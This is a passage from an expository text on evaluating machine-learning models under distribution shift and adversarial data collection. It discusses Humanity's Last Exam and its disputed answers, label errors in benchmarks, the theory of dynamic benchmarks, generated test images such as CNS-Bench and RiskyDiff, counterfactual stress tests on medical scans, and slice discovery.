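Collecting adversarial examples over many rounds seems to give better results than collecting them in one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of natural language inference examples. Models trained on them made 26 percent fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on examples written without a model to fool. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and contained fewer unintended clues to the answer.

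The two results are compatible because Wallace and colleagues used a small set of passages, which their writers could cover thoroughly, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to unrelated data. The results are encouraging for a system with a narrow operational domain, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one company's insurance policies, but they are much weaker evidence of a benefit for a general assistant.

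### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions from more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the project. The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first described the test, and *Nature* published a version in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

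Before submitting a question, the contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also had to be tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model was allowed to get it right, since it might have guessed.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. The organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection from the roughly 6,000 questions that remained. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

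The expert review had a serious gap. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions are supposed to be hard for specialists, so five minutes would often have been too short to find a mistake. Screening by the models could not catch mistakes either, because wrong answers tend to survive any adversarial filter. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these got past the models, they would have made up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers.

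| | Used for screening | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (questions without images) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% | 50% |

The screening models score above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Differences of a point or two at this level therefore mean little, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges.

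The high calibration errors (gaps between stated confidence and accuracy) partly reflect models' failure to recognise what they do not know, as the *Nature* paper argues, and partly the selection of questions that models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model claims 90 percent confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 of them right. On a test made only of the other 100, it would show 90 percent confidence and no correct answers, so it would look severely overconfident. This selection effect is strongest for the models used for screening. GPT-5's calibration error of 50 percent is better evidence of real overconfidence, because GPT-5 was not used to choose the questions.

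The best score on HLE questions without images rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 61.4 percent by September 2026. Some of that rise could come from models having seen the questions in training, since the 2,500 questions are public. But this is unlikely to explain most of it, given how much the same models improved at other tasks.

Even a perfect score on HLE would provide little information about risk. HLE consists of closed questions with short answers, and few people who use language models need answers to questions such as how many tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. According to the *Nature* paper, high accuracy would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

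### Disputed answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested its own system on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and found some of the official answers puzzling. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit that followed, in which FutureHouse's agent and independent experts checked the answers to 321 text-only questions. Published research supported about half of the answers and directly contradicted 29 percent (plus or minus 3.7 points). The remaining fifth or so depended on how one interprets the question.

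One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it. A model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong for a sensible answer. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, which rewarded contributors for defeating models and led some to write trick questions that no longer made sense.

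The benchmark's builders responded with their own review of a comparable set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. Most of the gap between 18 and 29 percent seems to come from the rule for counting an answer as wrong. The builders used several reviewers and let each question's author reply. When they instead counted every question to which a single expert objected, their estimate rose to 25 percent.

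Reasonable arguments support the stricter rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer, but the others had missed it. Some questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm. For others, the task is to pick the most plausible of the listed options, and an outside reviewer may wrongly treat them as open questions.

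But an author has an interest in defending a question that may have won a prize, and FutureHouse has an interest in showing that its agent's answers were correct when the test marked them wrong. For someone using the test, 25 percent is arguably the more useful number, since a model that contradicts a disputed answer has not clearly failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that FutureHouse also released a vetted set of questions, which avoids the problem but gives a smaller sample.

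Across all subjects, the builders estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. They based this on audits in which students from leading American universities worked through samples of questions in full. The effect on scores grows as models improve. When the best model got 13.4 percent right, disputed answers could account for at most 18 percent of its failures. At 61.4 percent, they could account for up to 40 percent. (This assumes that the questions without images are about as reliable as the rest.)

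### Simple questions with the errors removed

Label errors cause the opposite problem in old, easy benchmarks. Once models score around 95 percent, researchers tend to assume the remaining failures come from faulty questions, and they move on to harder benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

Researchers took samples from fifteen benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. If any model's answer differed from the official one, a person inspected the question. The researchers corrected official answers that were wrong and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory question described ten cattle stalls and then divided new cows among "the twenty stalls".

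| Benchmark | Task | Questions sampled | Removed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic in words | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Primary-school mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU | High-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| Winograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 |

Faulty questions explained more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks. The other failures were real, and on most tasks no model got everything right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" is. Most of the models got this wrong, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Several models also made a more systematic error. When asked which of two events happened second, they named the first one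 more than 85 percent of the time.

The second finding comes close to identifying a usable failure region, because an operator can recognise questions about the order of events and route them elsewhere. The tasks are also much closer to ordinary use than those in HLE. A firm that uses a model to read invoices should care more about mistakes in simple arithmetic than about mistakes in Biblical Hebrew.

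These results are for models available in January 2025. A newer model may well get the coffee question right, partly because the paper printed it, so a fair test of whether the weakness has gone would need new questions of the same type. Even a perfect score on the 274 questions in the cleaned GSM8K sample would only support the claim that a model fails at most about 1.1 in 100 questions of that kind.

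Vendrow and colleagues could also miss a faulty question if every model happened to agree with its official answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, offer a way to rank questions for inspection without anyone choosing which models to trust. They use a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model gives the official answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

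Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would give the official answer. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0. On a hard but sound question, stronger models do better and the version with d = 1 fits. If stronger models agree with the official answer less often than weaker ones, the version with d = 0 fits better and the answer is probably wrong.

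They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong official answers. Other strong models did most of the checking, so errors that strong models share could have distorted this figure. They also found mistakes from GSM8K and other old datasets in newer benchmarks whose builders had reused the questions. The method works only if some models do well. When HLE came out, almost every model failed almost every question, so a hard question would have looked like a faulty one.

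### What renewal can and cannot fix

HLE's builders plan a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will update with corrections and new questions. New questions address the problem of age because they cannot be in an existing model's training data and can be hard enough to separate current models. Regular updates also give builders a chance to correct wrong answers, which Land and Bikel find rarely happens after release.

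People have to write new questions whenever models can answer the old ones. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), prizes alone came to $200 per public question, and new questions now have to defeat models that answer most of the original set. Generating questions automatically would be cheaper, but the questions would vary only in ways the generator can produce.

Replacing the questions also makes progress harder to measure. If last year's model scored 40 percent on last year's questions and this year's model scores 35 percent on new ones, the new model could be worse or the questions could be harder. Running both models on both sets would show which, if the old model is still available. Builders could also keep some questions from one edition to the next, but those would become outdated too.

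Like a filtered set, a renewed test targets the weaknesses of whichever model its builders used, and old weaknesses can return unnoticed once writers stop looking for them. Keeping questions from earlier rounds helps catch returning weaknesses but not new ones.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how much repeated rounds can achieve in principle. They made the generous assumption that, in each round, people collect a fair random sample of the current model's errors. Developers then train a new model on everything collected so far, and its average error on that mixture is at most ε. After the last round, the models vote on the final prediction.

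The first few rounds help a lot. Suppose the first model trains on ordinary inputs, and each model errs on a share ε of inputs drawn from its own training mix. The second trains on equal parts of ordinary inputs and the first model's failures, so it errs on at most 2ε of either part. Both models are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of ordinary inputs. If a third model trains on equal parts of ordinary inputs, the first model's failures, and the second model's failures, the same reasoning limits the error of a majority vote to 11ε², or 0.11 percent when ε is 1 percent.

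After that, progress can stop. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds do not guarantee an error below the order of ε². For example, suppose every model gets the same 1 in 10,000 inputs wrong, plus another 0.99 percent of inputs that differ from round to round. The persistent inputs make up only 1 percent of each round's failures. A new model can get all of them wrong and still be 99 percent accurate on everything collected, so training does not force it to learn them. This could continue for about a hundred rounds.

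The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues found after 20 rounds. A design in which several sequences of rounds feed into one another can guarantee an error of order ε³, but it requires far more data collection and coordination. A benchmark's age and number of rounds are probably poor guides to how many rare failures it has found. The persistent inputs in the example could also be the most harmful.

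Shirali and colleagues also prove that wrong labels make the prospects worse. Suppose people mislabel 1 percent of inputs at random. If the model also errs on 1 percent of inputs, about half of its apparent failures are real. If it errs on only 0.1 percent, about 91 percent of its apparent failures are labelling mistakes, and another round of collection would gather mostly those. Label checking therefore has to become more accurate as models improve. For questions like HLE's, experts would need much longer than five minutes.

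## Generated test inputs with a controlled shift

Questions that people write to defeat a model, and photographs from a new hospital or country, differ from ordinary inputs in many ways at once, so a low score on them does not show what caused the mistakes. To separate the causes, an evaluator can change only one thing about an input and run the model on both versions. If the model does worse on the changed version, the change is the most likely reason.

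Let e(x) be 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let T(x) be the changed version of x. The average effect of the change over n inputs is

Δ = (1/n) Σ_i [ e(T(x_i)) − e(x_i) ]

Comparing two versions of the same inputs also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right before the change and 850 after it, because 70 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right. The standard error of the 5-point difference is about 0.9 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. An evaluator would then need about two and a half times as many images to get the same precision.

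A simulator makes it easy to change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Fei and colleagues, for example, moved a robot's camera and left the rest of the scene alone. This is harder with photographs, because someone who photographs a dog on a lawn and again in the snow will probably also change the light, the dog's pose and the distance to the camera. Researchers have therefore altered existing photographs by computer or, more recently, used image generators to make the changed version.

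### Fixed corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog to ImageNet's photographs. The corruptions don't change what a photograph shows, so it keeps its original label. Every model is tested on the same corruptions, whereas an attacker designs small perturbations to exploit one model's weaknesses.

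ImageNet-C popularised a score that separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. For each corruption, it adds up how much a model's error rises at each severity s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = Σ_s (E_s − E_0) / Σ_s (A_s − A_0)

E_s is the model's error rate at severity s, E_0 is its error rate on clean images, and A_s and A_0 are the same quantities for AlexNet. In a hypothetical case with two severities, a model's error rises from 20 percent on clean images to 35 and then 50 percent, while AlexNet's rises from 44 to 64 and then 84 percent. The increases over clean error total 45 points for the model and 60 for AlexNet, so the score is 0.75. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in this relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets that followed it.

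ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value as an out-of-distribution test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that current models train on huge image collections that already contain plenty of blur and compression artefacts. Recent models score close to the maximum on the older tests, and it is unclear whether they generalise better or have seen the distortions before. LAION-C instead uses six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. These were hard for current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

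Blurred images are still a fair test for someone whose cameras produce blur. However, Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that performance on blurred images is a poor guide to performance under other shifts. Blurring existing images also can't show how a model handles a dog on a beach or a plate on a lawn, which requires new images.

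### Matching the original data first

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. The obvious way to test a classifier on plates in the grass is to prompt the model with "a photo of a plate in the grass". In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which recognised the plate in only 2 percent of the pictures.

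Most of the failures seem to have come from the plates being empty rather than from the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the plates Stable Diffusion drew were empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. The images prompted with grass therefore differed from ImageNet in two ways, the grass and the missing food.

To avoid this, Vendrow and colleagues first teach the generator what each class looks like in the original data, using a technique called textual inversion:

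1. Add a new made-up word for the class to the generator's vocabulary, and represent it by a list of numbers that can be adjusted.
2. Show the generator the class's training images, each with a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the new word.
3. Adjust only those numbers, over 3,000 steps, to minimise the error the generator makes when it removes noise from the images. The rest of the generator stays as it was.
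4. Use the new word in prompts that name a shift, such as "in the grass".
5. Discard pictures that CLIP, the model that matches images to text, does not consider similar enough to both the class name and the description of the shift.

The resulting plates have food on them, like ImageNet's. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on each kind of picture.

| | Plates like ImageNet's | Empty plates |
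|---|---|---|
| No change of setting | 90% | 6% |
| In the grass | 75% | 2% |

The bottom right figure comes from the plain prompt and the others from the learned word, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the classifier loses about 15 points when the plate is on grass and 84 when the food is missing. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that the missing food was the cause. For a restaurant that wanted to use this classifier to count clean plates, the failure on empty plates would matter much more than the drop on grass.

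In a user study, crowd workers found that these pictures showed the intended object and shift more often than pictures from the Bing search engine. Pictures retrieved from a large collection of web images showed the shift about as reliably, but missed the object more often.

However, the filter could make the test too easy. Its similarity threshold for the class is set at a level that would reject 20 percent of ImageNet's own images. Those images are probably less typical and therefore harder to classify. The benchmark also leaves out any class with fewer than five images that pass the filter for a given shift, which tends to remove the combinations that are hardest to generate.

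Vendrow and colleagues then tested many ImageNet classifiers on 23 shifts. On average, accuracy fell by similar amounts on pictures of objects in water and pictures of objects under studio lighting. Classifiers that were more accurate on unshifted pictures also tended to be more accurate on the water pictures, but they had little advantage on the studio-lighting pictures. More generally, accuracy on unshifted pictures predicted accuracy better with new backgrounds than with new lighting. A buyer who expects unusual lighting should therefore be wary of choosing a model by its accuracy on unshifted pictures.

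### Raising a shift in steps

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) makes the amount of snow adjustable, so an operator can measure how much is too much, which a test of "snow" against "no snow" cannot show. It uses the same textual inversion to match its generated pictures to ImageNet, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the unshifted ones from 68 to 74 percent. Without this step, anyone comparing the results with those on real photographs would have attributed some errors caused by the generator to the snow.

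For each class and shift, they then train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator from "dog" towards "dog in heavy snow". The generator's weights become

θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA

where θ is the original set of weights and s is the strength of the shift. At s = 0 the picture is unshifted, and as s increases, the snow builds up. The adapter is switched off during the first quarter of the generation steps, when the picture's overall layout takes shape, so the object stays in roughly the same place.

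The failure point of a classifier f on a picture of class c is the smallest strength at which it gives the wrong answer:

s_fail = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

Plotting the shift strength at which a classifier fails on each of many pictures shows whether it deteriorates gradually or suddenly. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many of the cartoon-style failures came at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because classifiers switched to the ImageNet category "comic book". If so, some of these errors are rather harmless, since a cartoon of a dog could reasonably count as either a dog or a comic book.

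An average over all strengths can hide these differences. Suppose classifier A errs on 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of pictures at five increasing strengths of snow, and classifier B errs on 10, 10, 10, 60 and 60 percent. Both average 30 percent, but B is better in light snow and A is better in heavy snow. The real results for painting style showed the same kind of reversal, with a standard vision transformer doing better than other models at low strength and worse at high strength.

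The benchmark contains 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and measured robustness with the score from ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The standard vision transformer scored 0.926, and one of about the same size with a more modern training recipe scored 0.610. The other architectures they compared at that size differed by less, ranging from 0.574 to 0.790, so training seems to matter at least as much as architecture.

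Too strong a shift can destroy the object along with the background. If snow has completely covered a dog, a classifier that fails to find the dog hasn't made a mistake. Previous work removed such pictures by checking how well each one matched the class name according to CLIP. Dünkel and colleagues developed a filter that combines four tests, and compared it with the earlier check on a set of pictures they labelled by hand. Two of the tests compare the picture with text descriptions, and two compare it with the unshifted version of the same picture, using CLIP and another image model, DINOv2. The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four tests flag it.

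| | Plain CLIP filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|
| Off-class pictures removed | 90% | 88% |
| Valid pictures removed by mistake | 36% | 12% |
| Decisions that were correct | 65% | 88% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures are off-class. The plain filter would leave 5 off-class pictures and 608 valid ones, while the combined filter would leave 6 and 836. Off-class pictures would make up less than 1 percent of what remains in both cases, but the plain filter would discard 228 more valid pictures, many of them hard ones. As a result, the plain filter made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was on the hand-labelled pictures, while the combined filter gave a result similar to hand labelling.

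The strength s has no physical unit, so an operator cannot convert a failure point of 2 into centimetres of snow or metres of visibility. Without that conversion, the operator cannot use weather records to work out how often the model will fail. One remedy would be to photograph real scenes in different amounts of snow and find which values of s generate similar images.

Dünkel and colleagues made a rougher comparison with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes labelled weather conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's ordinary images stayed about 95 percent accurate on the generated weather up to a strength of 1.5 and began to decline at 2. Fog reduced accuracy the most. Even at the highest strength they tried, the model was more accurate than on the real photographs of bad weather. They attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and noise.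 The generated weather may also have been too mild, or the pictures too clean. If bad weather usually comes with bad image quality, the accuracy on real photographs is more useful to an operator.

### Steering a generator towards errors

The methods so far measure the effect of a shift that someone has chosen. An alternative is to use the generator to search for images that the classifier gets wrong. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called RiskyDiff. Its main difficulty is keeping each image true to its intended label, because the easiest way to stop a classifier from answering "cat" is to generate something that is not a cat.

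RiskyDiff uses a generator that accepts both a category name and a CLIP image embedding, a list of numbers that describes a picture's content. It draws random embeddings that resemble those of real images in the category, and keeps drawing until a small neural network predicts that the classifier will fail on one. This gives the search a promising start. At every step of generation, RiskyDiff then estimates what the finished picture x̂ will look like and calculates a guidance score:

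S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ h(x̂)·t_y

- ℓ(f(x̂), y) is the loss of the target classifier f when the correct category is y. It is high when the classifier gives that category a low probability.
- h(x̂) is the CLIP embedding of the picture, and t_y is the CLIP embedding of the category's name. Their product is high when the picture matches the name.
- λ sets how much the match counts relative to the loss. Yu and colleagues use 0.0001.

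The method nudges the picture in the direction that raises S fastest. It does this by changing the generator's estimate of the noise to be removed:

ε̂ = ε − g × √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ∇S / ‖∇S‖

Here ε is the original estimate, ∇S is the gradient of the score, and ᾱ_t is a fixed quantity that depends on how much noise remains. Dividing by the gradient's length leaves only its direction, so the guidance strength g controls the size of the adjustment. For ImageNet, g = 10.

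The table gives the share of generated ImageNet pictures that each classifier got wrong, out of 20,000 per method. AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser are earlier methods that also steer diffusion models towards pictures that classifiers get wrong.

| Target classifier | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.5% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.0% | 51.2% | 68.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 23.2% | 53.5% | 70.8% |
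| ViT-B/16 | 11.4% | 68.9% | 71.4% |

RiskyDiff is clearly the most productive of the three, although the AdvDiffuser results come from a reimplementation because its developers had not released their code. But these percentages don't measure how often a classifier will fail in use, because they also depend on the guidance strength. On another dataset, NICO++, Yu and colleagues varied only the guidance strength while testing the same ResNet-50. The error rate was 6.9 percent at a strength of 0.1, 40.2 percent at 10 and 73.8 percent at 50.

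The failure rate on a generated test set, like that on a filtered one, depends on how powerful the search is. If a classifier fails on 2 percent of ordinary pictures, and a search makes each failure 100 times as likely to turn up relative to a success, 67 percent of the pictures it produces will be failures. If the factor is 1,000, the share is 95 percent.

It is also uncertain whether the failures are genuine. At strengths above 20, Yu and colleagues noticed many more pictures that no longer showed their category, but they did not publish a human count of wrong labels at any strength. If 20 percent of the pictures behind the 71.5 percent figure no longer showed their category, and the classifier disagreed with the label on all of them, the failure rate on the valid pictures would be about 64 percent.

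The paper's main evidence that the labels are correct is indirect. If most of the labels were wrong, training a classifier on the generated pictures should make it worse. Adding RiskyDiff's pictures to the NICO++ training data raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on familiar conditions from 82.9 to 85.1 percent, while adding AdvDiffuser's lowered it to 81.5 and AdvDiff's to 80.1. This is good evidence that RiskyDiff keeps the category more often than the other two methods do, but a model can benefit from training data with quite a few wrong labels.

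Another experiment tested whether pictures made to fool ResNet-50 also fool other classifiers. On ImageNet they often did, with error rates of 39 to 43 percent. On NICO++ the rates were only 6 to 13 percent, so most of those pictures seem to depend on something peculiar to the ResNet-50. Errors by other classifiers are ambiguous evidence, because every good classifier would be marked wrong on a picture labelled "cat" that clearly shows a tiger.

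A search of this kind is probably best used to suggest failure regions. In one of RiskyDiff's pictures, the classifier misclassifies a gorilla with strong light and shadow on its face as a black-and-white colobus monkey. As with the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet-A, an evaluator would then need pictures of gorillas in a range of lighting, chosen without regard to the classifier's answers, to find out whether harsh light is a real failure region.

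### Predicting performance on a real scanner

The most direct way to check a generated test is to compare its results with results on real shifted data. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-rays and mammograms in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They generated test images to show how the same patient's image would have looked if it had come from a different scanner.

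The generator takes an image and facts about it, such as the scanner's manufacturer and the patient's recorded sex, and compresses the image into a set of hidden variables. To create a counterfactual, it keeps the hidden variables, changes one of those facts and rebuilds the image. Keeping the hidden variables is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy while the image's appearance changes.

For the X-rays, they trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. They used three network designs and trained each several times. They matched the real test images to the familiar ones by age group and presence of pneumonia, so that differences between patients would not distort the comparison. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks ill patients above healthy ones and is 1 if the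 ranking is perfect.

For comparison, they applied simple perturbations to the familiar images, such as changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness. Across the X-ray classifiers and both changes of scanner, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in performance was 0.93 for the counterfactual images and at most 0.30 for the simple perturbations. The counterfactual test also predicted the direction of the change correctly in every case, including the move to IDC's scanners, where performance improved.

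The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. It pools a shift that lowers performance with one that raises it, so a test can score well by distinguishing the two shifts, even if it ranks the classifiers poorly within each. Kendall's τ, which uses only rankings, was 0.49 (against 0.13 for the best perturbation). The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual change, which is more relevant to someone who wants to know how far performance will fall. Each row uses the perturbation that did best on that row, which an evaluator could not have known beforehand.

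| Change | Counterfactual images | Best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, to Philips scanners | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| X-rays, to IDC scanners | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| X-rays, to male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| X-rays, to female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Mammograms, to Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammograms, to Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammograms, to Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

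(For the mammograms, the task was to classify breast density, and the gap is in the AUROC, averaged over the four density classes.)

The advantage is large for two scanners and absent for the other three. With the Senograph 2000D, the counterfactual test correctly predicted a drop in performance but underestimated its size. A hospital could reasonably use the method to decide which scanners need a closer look, but should be reluctant to treat the predicted performance as a guarantee.

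The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses, so the method cannot simulate a scanner from which no images exist. It does save the work of diagnosing new images, which matters when a disease is rare. Pneumonia appears in about 2 percent of the X-rays in one of the test groups, so 400 newly labelled images would include only about eight cases, far too few to measure how well a classifier finds them.

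A hospital with unlabelled images from the new scanner could also try the confidence and agreement methods for predicting accuracy. Stammel and colleagues did not compare their method with these, and they applied each simple perturbation at only one strength. Their results are therefore better evidence against using brightness and contrast changes to simulate a new scanner than for choosing counterfactual images over every other method.

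### When generated images are a poor substitute

People generally have to check whether generated images still match their labels, but other models can do the checking instead. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) alter images step by step to raise a classifier's loss, and stop when a majority vote of large pretrained models no longer gives the original label. On this test, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.3 percent on ordinary ImageNet images to 30.6 percent on the altered ones. The vote takes little human work and probably removes many mislabeled images. But it also removes every valid image that it gets wrong, so it can't reveal weaknesses that the classifier shares with most of the voting models.

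Generated images may be too easy even when they are correctly labelled. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate objects from 113 categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Many combinations were strange, such as a bench in a swimming pool, yet a version of CLIP recognised the objects more often than it did in real photographs.

| Images | CLIP's accuracy |
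|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.6% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.9% |
| Generated, varied backgrounds | 95.8% |
| Generated, varied textures | 94.0% |
| Generated, varied materials | 93.8% |

To make the test hard, the researchers kept only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong. Students and 679 crowd workers then checked the labels, which left 4,835 images. A different version of CLIP got 21.9 percent of these right, compared with 68.0 percent on ImageNet. The unfiltered pictures suggest that CLIP handles most unusual backgrounds well, so the final score alone could make it look worse at them than it is.

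Newer image generators may make this worse. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used each to generate pictures of 200 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on the pictures and tested the classifiers on real photographs. A classifier trained on the same number of real photographs got 73.0 percent right. One trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, got 45.5 percent, and one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, got 9.9 percent.

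That experiment is about training data, but the paper also reports tests of classifiers trained on real photographs, whose accuracy rose on pictures from newer generators. When given only a category name, the newer generators tend to draw a clear, centred object against a plain or blurred background. Each picture looks realistic, but together they cover a narrow part of what real photographs contain. A classifier could do very well on them and still fail on a half-hidden object in a messy kitchen.

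Longer prompts reduce the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe real photographs in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts, which made the pictures much more varied but hardly improved fine detail. Part of the loss occurs before any picture is generated, when images are compressed to reduce the computation needed. When the researchers compressed and decompressed real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a classifier on the results, its accuracy on ordinary real photographs fell only from 73.0 to 70.5 percent. In a version of the test that kept only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6 to 37.6 percent.

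Generated images are a doubtful way to test for shifts that are mainly fine detail, such as a slightly scratched lens or a different weave of cloth. A low score could come from the generator's own artefacts, and a high score could mean that the detail never appeared. The generator may also produce something more familiar when the subject was rare in its training data. It is usually worth photographing a few dozen real examples of the shift to check the generated ones before relying on the result.

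### Changing the wording of a question

The same kind of experiment works with text, often with less doubt about the right answer. For example, a program can start with the question "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils does she have left?", replace the name and the numbers, and compute the new answer as boxes × pencils per box − pencils given away. It can also add an irrelevant sentence about the colour of the boxes to the original question, which should leave the answer at 19.

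If a model answers the original question correctly but often fails when only the name changes, it has probably memorised the question or learned a shortcut. Failures are harder to interpret when the numbers change. Replacing 4 and 6 with 417 and 683 makes the multiplication harder, so a drop in accuracy could reflect weak arithmetic. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the numbers about the same size, or by testing the calculation on its own.

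This approach also suits the error found in the cleaned-up language benchmarks, where several models named the earlier of two events when asked for the later one. A program can generate a passage in which one event follows another, with a question about which happened second. Because the program sets the order, the correct answer is clear whatever names and events it inserts. Swapping the two events would show whether a model tends to choose the first one mentioned or has trouble with particular events.

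A test of this kind should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, because a model that ignores part of its input will look perfectly robust when someone rewords that part. Fei and colleagues exposed this problem in OpenVLA-OFT by asking it for a different object.

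## Searching existing data for failure regions

An evaluator with a labelled test set can search it for failure regions before collecting or generating new data. The average error rate can hide these regions because a small group of inputs has little effect on it. The hypothetical pedestrian detector, for example, was wrong on 40 percent of foggy images but only 1.75 percent of all images in the place where fog was rare.

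*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had learned to look for the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the records showed who had a drain, an evaluator could score patients with and without one separately. Often no such record exists, and nobody knows beforehand which property to record.

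Slice discovery is the search for such slices without labels that define them. Most methods follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Run every test example through a neural network that gives similar embeddings to similar examples.
2. Add the correct label and the tested model's answer, or its loss.
3. Group examples that have similar embeddings and on which the model often fails.
4. Look at each group and describe in words what its members have in common.
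5. Collect new examples that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

The embedding limits what the later steps can find. If it contains no information about snow, for example, no clustering method will separate stop signs in snow from other stop signs.

### Spotlight and Domino

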